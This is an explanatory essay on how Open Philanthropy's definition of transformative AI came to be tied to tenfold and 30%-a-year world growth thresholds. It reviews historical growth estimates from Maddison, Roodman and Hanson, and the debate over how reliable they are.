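# Where the tenfold growth and 30 percent thresholds for transformative AI came from

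## The two thresholds and the growth figures they rest on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, gave the term this meaning in 2016, and its staff later tied it to the growth of the world economy. That work produced two thresholds, one at ten times today's growth rate and the other at growth of 30% a year.

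Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and gave no growth figure. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra interpreted the comparison as a tenfold acceleration in growth, to roughly 20 to 30% a year. Another colleague, Tom Davidson, took the top of that range in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which defined "explosive growth" as anything above 30% a year. The tenfold and 30% thresholds are the same only if the economy now grows at 3% a year. If it grows at 2%, a tenfold increase gives 20%, and economists have good reasons to quote either 2% or 3%, depending on what they are measuring.

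### Why a grantmaker needed a definition

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion for causes including malaria vaccines and farm animal welfare, and it had funded work on AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

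Open Philanthropy could fund almost anything, so it had to compare causes that have little in common. It scored them on importance, on how much money they already attracted, and on how far additional money would help. Importance meant how many people a cause affects and how deeply. Karnofsky wanted the grantmaker to consider unlikely but very large outcomes, and asked what the highest imaginable impact of each cause would be. For US policy, that might be a reform worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought that scale was too small for AI, and proposed starting from the most significant developments in history and asking whether anything in the cause could compare. Usually nothing would, but Karnofsky believed there was a serious possibility that something in AI could.

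This is why the definition specifies the effects of AI and leaves its abilities open. A funder with this question needs to know how large the change would be and roughly when to expect it, but not whether an AI system is conscious or can do everything a person can.

Davidson took up the subject because a growth rate is easier to compare with an economic forecast than an analogy to the industrial revolution is. If economists had strong grounds to expect world growth of about 3% a year until 2100, those grounds would also rule out AI that raised growth to 20 or 30% this century. Using a growth rate therefore let growth economists challenge Open Philanthropy's expectations about AI.

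### What goes into world growth

Both thresholds refer to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It is the worldwide counterpart of gross domestic product (GDP), which measures one country's output. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), the blog post that accompanied the 2021 report, describes two ways to calculate GWP. One adds up the value of all the goods and services bought during the year, such as food, clothes, haircuts and music subscriptions. The other multiplies the world's population by average income. The totals roughly agree because the money one person spends becomes someone else's income.

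GWP doubles if there are twice as many people with the same income, or the same number of people with twice the income. In terms of goods, it doubles if factories make twice as many phones, or the same number of phones worth twice as much. The growth rates here are always real, meaning adjusted for inflation. If every price rises by 30% in a year and output stays the same, real growth is zero.

Because GWP is population times average income, its growth rate is close to the sum of theirs. If population grows at a rate n and average income at a rate y, then GWP grows each year by a factor of

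(1 + n) × (1 + y) = 1 + n + y + ny

and for rates of a few percent the last term is too small to matter. The twentieth century makes a convenient example. *The Reality of Economic Growth*, a textbook chapter, gives a world population of 1,625 million in 1900 and 6,120 million in 2000, with output per person of $850 and $8,175 in the prices of the year 2000. Population therefore grew by about 1.3% a year and average income by about 2.3%. The sum is 3.6%, and the exact product gives 3.65%. Over the hundred years world output rose about 36-fold, from $1.4 trillion to $50 trillion.

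Davidson puts growth since 1900 at "about 3%". The gap between that and 3.65% is normal for data of this kind, but multiplying both figures by ten also widens it, to 30% versus more than 36%.

Economists often separate rich and poor countries because income per person, or GDP per capita, grows differently in each. The frontier is the country or group of countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person, and most studies use the United States to represent it. After inflation, American GDP per capita grew from around $3,000 in 1870 to above $50,000 in 2014, at a remarkably steady rate. Davidson gives the average as 1.8% a year over 150 years, which economists usually round to 2%. Frontier countries have nobody ahead of them to copy, so their incomes grow only as fast as people find and adopt new technologies and better ways of working.

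Countries behind the frontier can adopt existing technology, and this catch-up growth can be much faster than growth at the frontier. According to *Economic Growth*, another textbook chapter, China's output per person grew by 9% a year from 1984 into the 2000s, while India's grew by about 4% a year in the 1990s and approached 7 to 8% in the following decade. China's growth was among the fastest sustained for so long by any large country, yet it was less than a third of the rate in Davidson's threshold. China was also a single country adopting technology from others, whereas the threshold applies to the whole world.

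World growth is the sum of growth in frontier income, catch-up growth and population growth. Output per person in the richest countries, the frontier, grows about 2% a year, and catch-up and population growth bring growth in total world output to about 3%. Ten times "today's growth rate" is therefore about 20% or 30%, depending on which rate is used.

The split also shows that a tenfold acceleration of GWP requires more than a tenfold acceleration of average income. If population keeps growing at 1% a year, world growth of 3% corresponds to income growth of about 2%, and world growth of 30% to income growth of almost 29%, more than fourteen times as fast. Population would have to grow much faster to close some of this gap, but United Nations projections imply that it will not double again this century.

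Even the current figure for world growth depends on how countries are weighted. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1% for that year, as reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). This headline rate weights each country by what its output would buy at common prices, which gives more weight to poorer and faster-growing economies, where prices are lower. With countries weighted at market exchange rates, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, forecast 2.6% for the same year. Tenfold growth would therefore be 31% on the first measure and 26% on the second. Growth also varies widely from year to year. At market exchange rates the world economy shrank by 3.0% in 2020 and grew by 6.5% in 2021, so a baseline of 3% makes sense only as an average over decades.

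### Doubling times

Growth rates are hard to picture, and for this reason much of the writing on the subject uses doubling times: the number of years an economy needs to become twice as large. An economy that grows at a constant rate g is (1 + g)^T times its original size after T years. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so that 3% is 0.03. For that rate the formula gives 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years.

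| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

A common shortcut for estimating doubling time is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works well at 2 or 3% but less well at high rates. For 30% it gives 2.3 years, which is too short.

Davidson writes that GWP now doubles every 20 to 30 years and would double every two to three years under explosive growth. By the formula, those doubling times correspond to growth of 2.3 to 3.5% a year now and 26 to 41% a year under explosive growth. A rate of 20% is below the second range, since the economy would need nearly four years to double. Both 20% and 30% are described as "about ten times faster", but after a decade, the economy that grew at 30% is more than twice the size of the one that grew at 20%,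 as the last column of the table shows.

The formula holds only while the growth rate is constant, which is called exponential growth. When the rate itself rises over time, growth is super-exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. A doubling time calculated from a single year's rate then reflects the economy's speed at that moment, but overestimates how long the next doubling will take.

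### What 30% a year would look like

The IMF put the value of world output in 2026 at about $126 trillion at market exchange rates. Growth of 2.6% would add a little over $3 trillion to that in a year, while growth of 30% would add about $38 trillion.

Davidson's post describes what growth at ten times the present pace would mean for technology. One year would bring ten years of progress in housing, medical care, computers, software, engineering, agriculture and the sciences. A decade at that pace would match the technological and economic progress of the past hundred years.

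Davidson illustrates a tenfold speed-up with two historical examples, electrification and the mobile phone. Between about 1880 and 1950, factories in Britain and the United States moved from steam and water power to electric power, and electricity reached households. At ten times the speed, this 70-year change would have taken 7 years. The first commercial mobile phone, sold from 1983, took ten hours to charge and gave half an hour of talk time. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. Davidson says this change would have taken 4 years at ten times the speed.

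In both cases invention was only part of the work. People also had to wire the houses, rebuild the factories, put up the phone masts and sell billions of handsets. A technology adds to measured growth when people make and use it. If AI systems made discoveries ten times faster but firms and households adopted them at the usual speed, the world would not reach the threshold.

The arithmetic behind the illustrations is approximate, though close enough to convey what life at that speed would be like. Ten years of growth at 3% make the economy 34% larger, slightly more than one year at 30%. Compounding widens the gap over longer spans. A century at 3% multiplies output by 19 and a decade at 30% multiplies it by about 14, so matching a century of 3% growth would take a little over eleven years at 30%.

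A larger assumption is that output and technology would speed up together. Davidson allows that the speedup could be uneven, so that fundamental physics might advance no faster than today if other sectors grew fast enough to bring total growth to ten times the present rate. But GWP can also grow because people or machines produce more of the same things. An economy that rapidly built identical factories could in principle grow by 30% a year for a while with little new technology, and would pass the threshold without resembling either of the historical examples. Davidson adds that explosive growth would not necessarily be good, since that depends on its effects on human welfare and the planet.

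## 2016 to 2019: a definition by historical comparison, without a growth figure

In May 2016, Karnofsky chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions as a yardstick for AI. In the agricultural revolution, hunter-gatherers took up farming and settled down. Karnofsky believed that both revolutions had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. In a footnote to the version on the Open Philanthropy site, he added that he thought this view "relatively uncontroversial" among people who had studied the matter.

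Karnofsky gave two further reasons for the choice. First, both revolutions seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas that people developed by applying their intelligence, and AI might one day supply intelligence of that kind. Second, they show that such upheavals do happen. Since there have been two in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300, Karnofsky thought it a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. The closest the post comes to a growth threshold is his remark that each revolution raised the pace of innovation and growth, and so arguably made further transitions more likely.

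### The two definitions

Karnofsky's Definition #1, which he called rough and conceptual, covers AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this left so much to judgment, he wrote a more detailed Definition #2. AI meets it by fitting any one of three descriptions:

1. AI systems that could do everything human scientists do in developing some new technology, without human help, where that technology goes on to win wide credit as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
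2. AI systems that could do the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over 50% of total world wages, or both. They must manage this unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
3. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre, if it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition on this scale.

The descriptions of AI scientists and of AI-centred technology both compare the change to the two revolutions, so they are no more exact than Definition #1 about how large it must be. Only the description of jobs and wages can be checked without deciding what counts as "comparable".

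Karnofsky meant the term to be less restrictive than others then in use, such as artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Such a machine would probably pass the jobs-and-wages test unless it cost much more than human workers, an exception Karnofsky thought minor because computing tends to get cheaper quickly. But AI with only a few strong abilities could also be transformative, for instance by speeding up one very important area of science. In a 2024 guide to their writings on AI, Open Philanthropy staff used the term more narrowly, for systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically alter the course of civilisation.

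### What the 50% test measures

The jobs-and-wages test put a number into the definition four years before anyone at Open Philanthropy proposed a tenfold acceleration. The number is a share of the work people did in a fixed year. Fixing the year matters because people move into new jobs as machines take over old ones. Otherwise, AI could keep taking over tasks without ever reaching half of the current total.

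AI could also affect very different shares of the world's jobs and wages. Wages are far higher in rich countries, so AI that replaced office workers there might do work that accounts for half of the world's wages but a much smaller share of its jobs. Karnofsky's definition joins the two measures with "and/or", so meeting either one is enough.

The test concerns what AI systems could do at a competitive cost, while growth depends on how widely and how fast people adopt them. Suppose that systems that passed the test eventually doubled world output, on top of ordinary growth of 3% a year. Growth would average about 5.4% a year if the doubling took thirty years, and about 18% if it took five. The share of work that AI could do is the same in both cases, so converting the 50% figure into a growth rate requires further assumptions about how much output AI would add and how quickly.

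Karnofsky thought AI with such broad abilities would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, but he did not estimate its size. He also thought such AI would probably far surpass people in some fields and so fit one of the other descriptions.

### How precise Karnofsky meant to be

Karnofsky called Definition #2 "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the second would quite likely meet the first. AI that could do most of the world's work cheaply would meet Definition #2 even if governments kept it out of most workplaces and it caused no transition. AI that never worked alone could meet Definition #1 by helping human scientists develop the technology behind a new industrial revolution, yet fit none of the three detailed descriptions in Definition #2.

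The detailed definition was meant to help people imagine how they would judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived, so two careful people could disagree even after the event. Karnofsky still used the definition for a forecast, putting the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more.

The jobs-and-wages test made some survey evidence relevant to this forecast. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked AI researchers when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In one group of leading researchers, the median answer for a 10% chance was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky thought the survey's standard was more demanding than his own, which would make its dates conservative for his forecast. He also suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought, and he gave more weight to long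 discussions with a few technical advisers. There was no comparable survey evidence about a new industrial revolution, and respondents to a question about one would each have had to decide what it meant.

### Why Open Philanthropy had to explain itself again

By 2019 it was clear that even the simple definition did not work well on its own. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reported that most people who met the definition misunderstood it unless they already knew the organisation's work. He thought the mistake understandable, because commentators were then writing a great deal about a "fourth industrial revolution" brought by AI and other technologies, and they usually meant something much smaller than Open Philanthropy did.

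Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, and marked the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. The measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around any of these events. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it came before recorded history, so in practice the comparison had narrowed to the first industrial revolution.

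Muehlhauser also wrote in the note that he thought there was a decent chance that developments within a few decades would more or less "lock in" AI's full effect, even if the effect itself came later, just as the industrial revolution may have made later changes almost certain by 1810, when most of them had yet to happen. World growth figures for 1810 would have shown little sign of those changes. By this reading, AI could already have become transformative while growth figures still looked normal.

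### Six measures of the industrial revolution

The chart came from a longer piece, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which Muehlhauser had published on his own website in 2017. It was a personal project and did not represent Open Philanthropy's position. Muehlhauser looked for measures of human well-being with estimates going back to 1000 BCE, and found usable figures for income and five others.

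| Aspect of well-being | Measure | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Economic well-being | GDP per capita, 1990 prices | About $90 to $200 until 1800; $6,539 in 2000 |
| Economic well-being | Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone for most of history; a steady fall since the early 1800s |
| Physical health | Life expectancy at birth | About 25 to 30 years before industry; about 36 years more by 2000 |
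| Energy | Kilocalories captured per person per day | Very slow rise until just after 1800, then a steep one |
| Technology | Score for war-making capacity | Below 0.2 points before 1600; 250 points in 2000 |
| Political freedom | Share of people living in a democracy | 0.69% in 1800, then a steep rise |

War-making capacity is an odd measure of well-being, but Muehlhauser chose it as a stand-in for technology in general. He reasoned that a society able to fly bombs around the world can also fly people and goods. Historians have also kept unusually good records of wars. He wanted to include happiness and the quality of social life, but nobody had measured them until recently. He also tried to estimate what share of people had lived in slavery, but gave up.

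The data are weaker than they look on a single chart. Muehlhauser drew the early part of the life-expectancy curve as a slowly rising line to match what historians generally believe. The figures for energy and war-making come from the historian Ian Morris and cover only the leading regions of East and West. The democracy ratings begin in 1800, and Muehlhauser entered zero for every earlier year. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the changes, but said this assumption was quite plausibly wrong.

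A sharp upward bend in a historical curve does not prove that growth sped up, because on an ordinary scale anything that grows at a constant percentage rate looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward. On a logarithmic scale, constant growth appears as a straight line. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) plots average world GDP and war-making capacity on a logarithmic scale from 2000 BCE onward, and both curves still turn sharply upward at the industrial revolution, so growth in at least those two measures did accelerate.

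Muehlhauser's most useful comparison for conveying scale was with a universal cure for cancer. It would add an estimated 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less elsewhere, whereas world life expectancy has risen by about 36 years since industrialisation. He estimated that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, yet even this left no lasting mark on the long-run curves. He was willing to call a change for the worse "transformative" too, and guessed that he would start to worry seriously about a "reverse industrial revolution" if an event killed 15% of humanity. A threshold for faster growth leaves out such changes, as well as AI surveillance that changed how people live without making them richer.

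### What a forecaster still lacked

Researchers forecasting AI timelines in these years mostly asked when machines would be able to do human work. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, with support from Open Philanthropy among others. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. They asked other respondents when every occupation would be automated, which is logically much the same thing, and the 50% point for that group was 122 years.

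The median respondent to the survey gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of such machines, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Another question was about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and so speeds up its own improvement. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which compares answers to this question since 2016, the question said technological progress could become "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. So people who studied the future of AI were already discussing a factor of ten, but they applied it to technology, and the survey did not translate it into economic growth.

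In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) noted that specialists had not agreed on how much change the term "transformative AI" required. They defined it as AI that replaces people in at least 50% of economically useful work. In their survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018, they avoided the term and asked about percentages of the tasks people are paid to do. The median respondent expected an even chance that AI systems could do 50% of these tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

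Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four published definitions of transformative AI and found all of them, including Karnofsky's, somewhat ambiguous. They objected that it was still unclear what would count as a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". They proposed separating levels of change, from nuclear weapons, which transformed one important area of life, to electricity, which spread through the whole economy, to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which altered civilisation as a whole.

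Turning the comparison into an economic forecast still required choosing a quantity to measure. The size of the industrial revolution varies greatly across Muehlhauser's measures. Life expectancy slightly more than doubled, average income rose more than thirtyfold, and war-making capacity rose more than a thousandfold.

Choosing income as the measure is not enough, because the size of a rise depends on how long it takes. By the figures Muehlhauser used, world income per person went from about $200 in 1800 to $6,539 in 2000, a 33-fold increase. If American income per person kept growing at its long-run 1.8% a year, it would rise 35-fold over the next two centuries. Judged by size alone, ordinary growth would then count as a second industrial revolution. A useful test therefore has to measure how much faster the economy grows than it does now.

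It also requires a multiplier, and calculating one from the industrial revolution requires an estimate of growth before it. Muehlhauser quoted the economic historian Gregory Clark, who wrote that growth in economic efficiency in successful economies went from close to zero to close to 1% a year. If "close to zero" means 0.1%, growth became ten times as fast, and if it means 0.02%, fifty times as fast.

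## How much the industrial revolution sped up growth: the estimates available by 2020

Clark's "close to zero" is too vague to give a growth ratio, which requires a growth rate from before industrialization and one from after. By 2020 several long historical series included both. Most of their figures come from Angus Maddison, an economic historian who spent much of his career estimating the population and output of the world's regions back to the year 1.

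OECD's *The World Economy*, a website for one of Maddison's books, gives the outline. Between 1000 and 1820 the world's population quadrupled and average income rose by about 50%, so total output rose about sixfold. Between 1000 and 1998 it rose nearly 300-fold, which leaves a rise of about 50-fold after 1820. A rise by a factor F over T years corresponds to a yearly growth rate of

F^(1/T) − 1

which comes to 0.22% for the 820 years before 1820 and 2.2% for the 178 years after. On these figures the growth of total output became ten times as fast. The same calculation for average income gives 0.05% before 1820 and 1.2% after, a growth ratio of about 25.

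### Growth rates since the year 1

An outline with a single break in 1820 doesn't show when growth sped up. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy needed a series with more dates for a statistical study of long-run growth. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) estimates world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with three even rougher figures reaching back to 1 million BCE. Roodman multiplied population by average income at each date. His population figures come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones before 1500, and mostly from Maddison after that. His incomes for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onward also come from Maddison. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he assumed $400 per person per year in 1990 prices, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. He filled the gaps by assuming income moved in step with population.

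Roodman also assembled a series of income per person in France as a stand-in for the frontier. French records are good from the late thirteenth century, and France was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times. The growth rates below follow from his figures.

| Period | World output, growth per year | World output per person | French output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.00% | no figure |
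| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.06% | no figure |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.43% | 1.0% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.84% | 1.1% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

World economic growth rose in stages over about 250 years. The growth rate almost tripled in 1700–1820, when few places had any modern industry, and nearly nine tenths of the growth in that period came from population. Growth reached 3% a year, the rate people now treat as normal, only after 1950.

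Industrialisation began in Britain, and even there growth was slow at first. British income per person grew by about 0.4% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, the classic decades of the industrial revolution. That was less than a quarter of the modern frontier rate of 1.8%. Growth rose to about 1% a year in the second half of the century.

### Ratios from 2 to 100

A growth ratio is a later growth rate divided by an earlier one, and it depends heavily on the dates chosen. These ratios again use Roodman's figures.

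| Before | After | World output | World output per person | French output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 1820–1870 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 18 |
| 1700–1820 | 1870–1913 | 4.0 | 20 | 26 |
| 1500–1820 | 1820–2019 | 7.5 | 32 | 75 |
| 1000–1820 | 1820–2019 | 10.5 | 24 | no figure |
| 1500–1820 | 1950–2019 | 12.5 | 55 | 108 |
| 1–1820 | 1950–2019 | 31 | 96 | 70 |

For total output, the speed-up is larger if the comparison starts earlier, because growth was slower further back. It is also larger if the comparison ends later, since growth kept increasing until the decades after the Second World War. World growth less than doubled between the eighteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, but comparing the whole period since the year 1 with the decades since 1950 gives a thirtyfold speed-up.

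The choice between total output and output per person matters even more. Before 1820 the world's extra output mostly went to supporting a larger population, so total output grew noticeably while average income barely moved. Dividing the later growth rate of average income by a rate so close to zero gives a very large speedup. Roots of Progress' *The Flywheel* makes a case for total output because gradual acceleration over the whole of human history is easier to see in that measure. A reader more interested in how well people lived would prefer income per person, which rose quickly only from the nineteenth century.

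"Tenfold" is a reasonable figure for a threshold based on total world output. If the earlier period covers several centuries before 1820 and the later one is long enough to average out booms and wars, total output grew about 7 to 13 times as fast in the later period. For example, it grew 0.31% a year in 1500–1820 and 3.1% a year in 1913–2019, a ratio of almost exactly ten. Cotra's choice in 2020 of two growth rates with a ratio of ten was therefore in line with the data. Someone else could have chosen a ratio of 4, since world growth had risen about fourfold by the end of the nineteenth century, or a ratio of 30 or 50, based on growth in income per person.

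Karnofsky's definition also named the agricultural revolution, for which the growth ratios are larger and even less certain. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 0.005% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and by 0.07% a year from then until the year 1, which gives a ratio of 16. If the earlier period starts in 300,000 BCE instead, the ratio is about 130.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had arrived at ratios above 100 two decades before Roodman's paper. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divided economic history into a few long "growth modes", each with a constant growth rate. Hanson used estimates of world output that the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population figures reaching back to 1 million BC. He replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, which begin with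 about 10,000 people 2 million years ago.

Hanson's simplest model adds up several quantities, each growing at a constant rate. If a small, fast-growing sector appears within a large, slow-growing economy, it adds almost nothing to the total at first. Because it doubles far more often than the rest, it eventually becomes the larger part, and the whole economy's growth rate approaches that of the new sector. Hanson needed four such quantities to match the data. One of them doubled every 58 years and had no obvious historical meaning, and it seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than simple addition allows.

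Hanson therefore preferred a formula that lets the speed of each transition vary. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. A large value of a makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and a value close to zero spreads the change over a long time. Hanson's fit gave a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, and he thought this made sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the change from farming to industry it gave a = 0.094, which means a very gradual transition. He suggested that these two modes had helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

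| Mode | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year | Became dominant | Doubling time shorter than in previous mode by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC | not applicable |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BC | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | AD 2020 | 144 |

The factor of 144 for industry is more than ten times the ratio in Maddison's outline, for two reasons. Hanson's farming rate is an average over nearly seven thousand years, and by 1500–1820 the world economy was already growing about four times as fast as that. His industrial rate, a doubling every 6.3 years, is one that the world economy has never reached. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he explained the gap by saying that the transition was still under way. Actual growth since 1950 has been about 50 times his farming rate.

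World growth since then has been slower than Hanson's fit implied. In his fit, the two modes contribute equally in 2020, when the formula gives growth halfway between their separate rates, or nearly 6% a year. World output in Roodman's series grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, and the IMF's forecasts for 2026 are lower.

Hanson then asked what a further mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. He used three past speed-ups: hunting to farming, farming to industry, and the shift from animal brain growth to the first human hunters. The largest animal brains had doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, and he compared that pace with the hunters' growth. Shortening the industrial doubling time by the same factor as each speed-up gave a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, the economy would double almost 23 times in a year. His four-part sum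 gave longer doubling times, from about 18 days to four years.

Hanson was less confident about the date of the next transition than about the speed. If the industrial mode lasted through as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming mode had, the transition should already have come, in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. He also tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-part sum then predicted that world output would rise 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the formula he preferred predicted only 22-fold.

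Two or three past transitions are very few to predict another from, and one of Hanson's three concerns the size of animals' brains. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky saw no strong reason to think that growth modes follow a regular pattern in timing or speed, but he considered Hanson's projection a reasonable best guess if they do.

Hanson also modelled machine intelligence directly and found a much smaller speedup. A comment on *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes another of his papers, in which world output grows by 4.3% a year without machine intelligence and by 45% with it, "ten times higher". Hanson derived this tenfold increase from an economic model, not from the industrial revolution.

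### Roodman's equation

Roodman's statistical model has no separate modes. It makes growth depend on the size of the economy:

g = s × Y^B

Here g is the growth rate, Y is world output, and s and B are constants that he estimated. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Any value above zero makes growth super-exponential. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from the data since 10,000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.05. Since 2^0.55 is about 1.46, each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

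A standard explanation in economics for why a larger economy might grow faster is that any number of people can use the same idea, whereas one person's use of a plough prevents others from using it. In a blog post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman illustrates this with an economy that doubles its workers, factories and skills. With the same technology, it produces twice as much. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much as before, so the next round of growth is even bigger.

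In the same equation, output reaches infinity at a definite date. If the growth rate rises by 46% each time output doubles, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14, the one after that about 9, and the whole infinite series about 63. Roodman's preferred estimate put the median date of this "explosion" at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

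The Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already found this pattern in 1960. They fitted a similar equation to two thousand years of population figures and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, though they were evidently joking about the exact day. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

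Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the simple equation stops working at some point, because new ideas take time to spread and the Earth receives only so much energy. He thought the prediction might still point toward much faster growth or toward collapse, and he considered AI the most plausible cause of a new acceleration.

Roodman added random shocks to the equation so that he could calculate how surprising each historical figure was. The model mostly matched the long record well. To test it on the industrial revolution, he fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile of the simulations for those years, and those since 1990 were low. He concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that growth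 in recent decades has been slower and steadier than his equation predicts.

His estimate of s is 0.000147, with output measured in billions of 1990 dollars. For 2019 output of $73.6 trillion, the equation gives growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, used DeLong's figures and also found that growth had dropped far behind the trend during the twentieth century. Its estimates correspond to a B of between 0.5 and 0.75.

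In Roodman's equation, growth rises smoothly with output, so the industrial revolution has no growth ratio of its own. Growth becomes ten times as fast whenever output rises about 65-fold, which takes six doublings. World output reached 65 times its 1820 level by about 2006, so the equation gives a tenfold acceleration between those dates, but it would give a different number for any other pair of dates. A tenfold speed-up is a more natural description of the industrial era in Hanson's terms, because he has a single jump to measure. The industrial revolution appears to have been partly a jump and partly a smooth acceleration, given how far the nineteenth century stood above Roodman's simulations.

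### How far to trust the early figures

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it and considered most of the early data extremely unreliable. For example, a much-cited 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer uses population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC that, as far as Garfinkel could tell, came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel was confident that growth did speed up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thought a one-off change in that period fitted the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

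The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the essay. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were very noisy, and noted that an error by a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 would be enough to change the pattern. He still favoured a continuous acceleration, because growth had clearly kept rising after 1500, when the data are better. Roodman, also replying under Garfinkel's essay, pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1. Output would still race toward infinity with any B above zero, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. He was nevertheless open to the idea that growth had sped up in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

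This dispute matters mainly for forecasts of future growth. World growth was a few tenths of a percent a year before 1820 and about 3% a year in the past century, which is consistent with either a jump or a smooth curve. Karnofsky wrote in his note on the debate that nobody disputes that growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution. He judged the long record a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with steady acceleration. If better data showed a series of separate growth modes instead, he thought his case for a future growth explosion would be somewhat weaker but would still stand.

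The doubts about the data affect some growth ratios more than others. Roodman allowed for population errors of 25% either way in 1700 and 75% in the year 1, ranges he took from a database of historical land use. Interpolating between those dates gives about 31% for 1500. If world output in 1500 was 31% lower than his figure, growth from 1500 to 1820 was 0.43% a year, and the speed-up to the post-1950 rate was ninefold. If output was 31% higher, growth was 0.23% and the speed-up was seventeenfold. An error of this size therefore changes the ratio for total output but leaves it on the order of ten.

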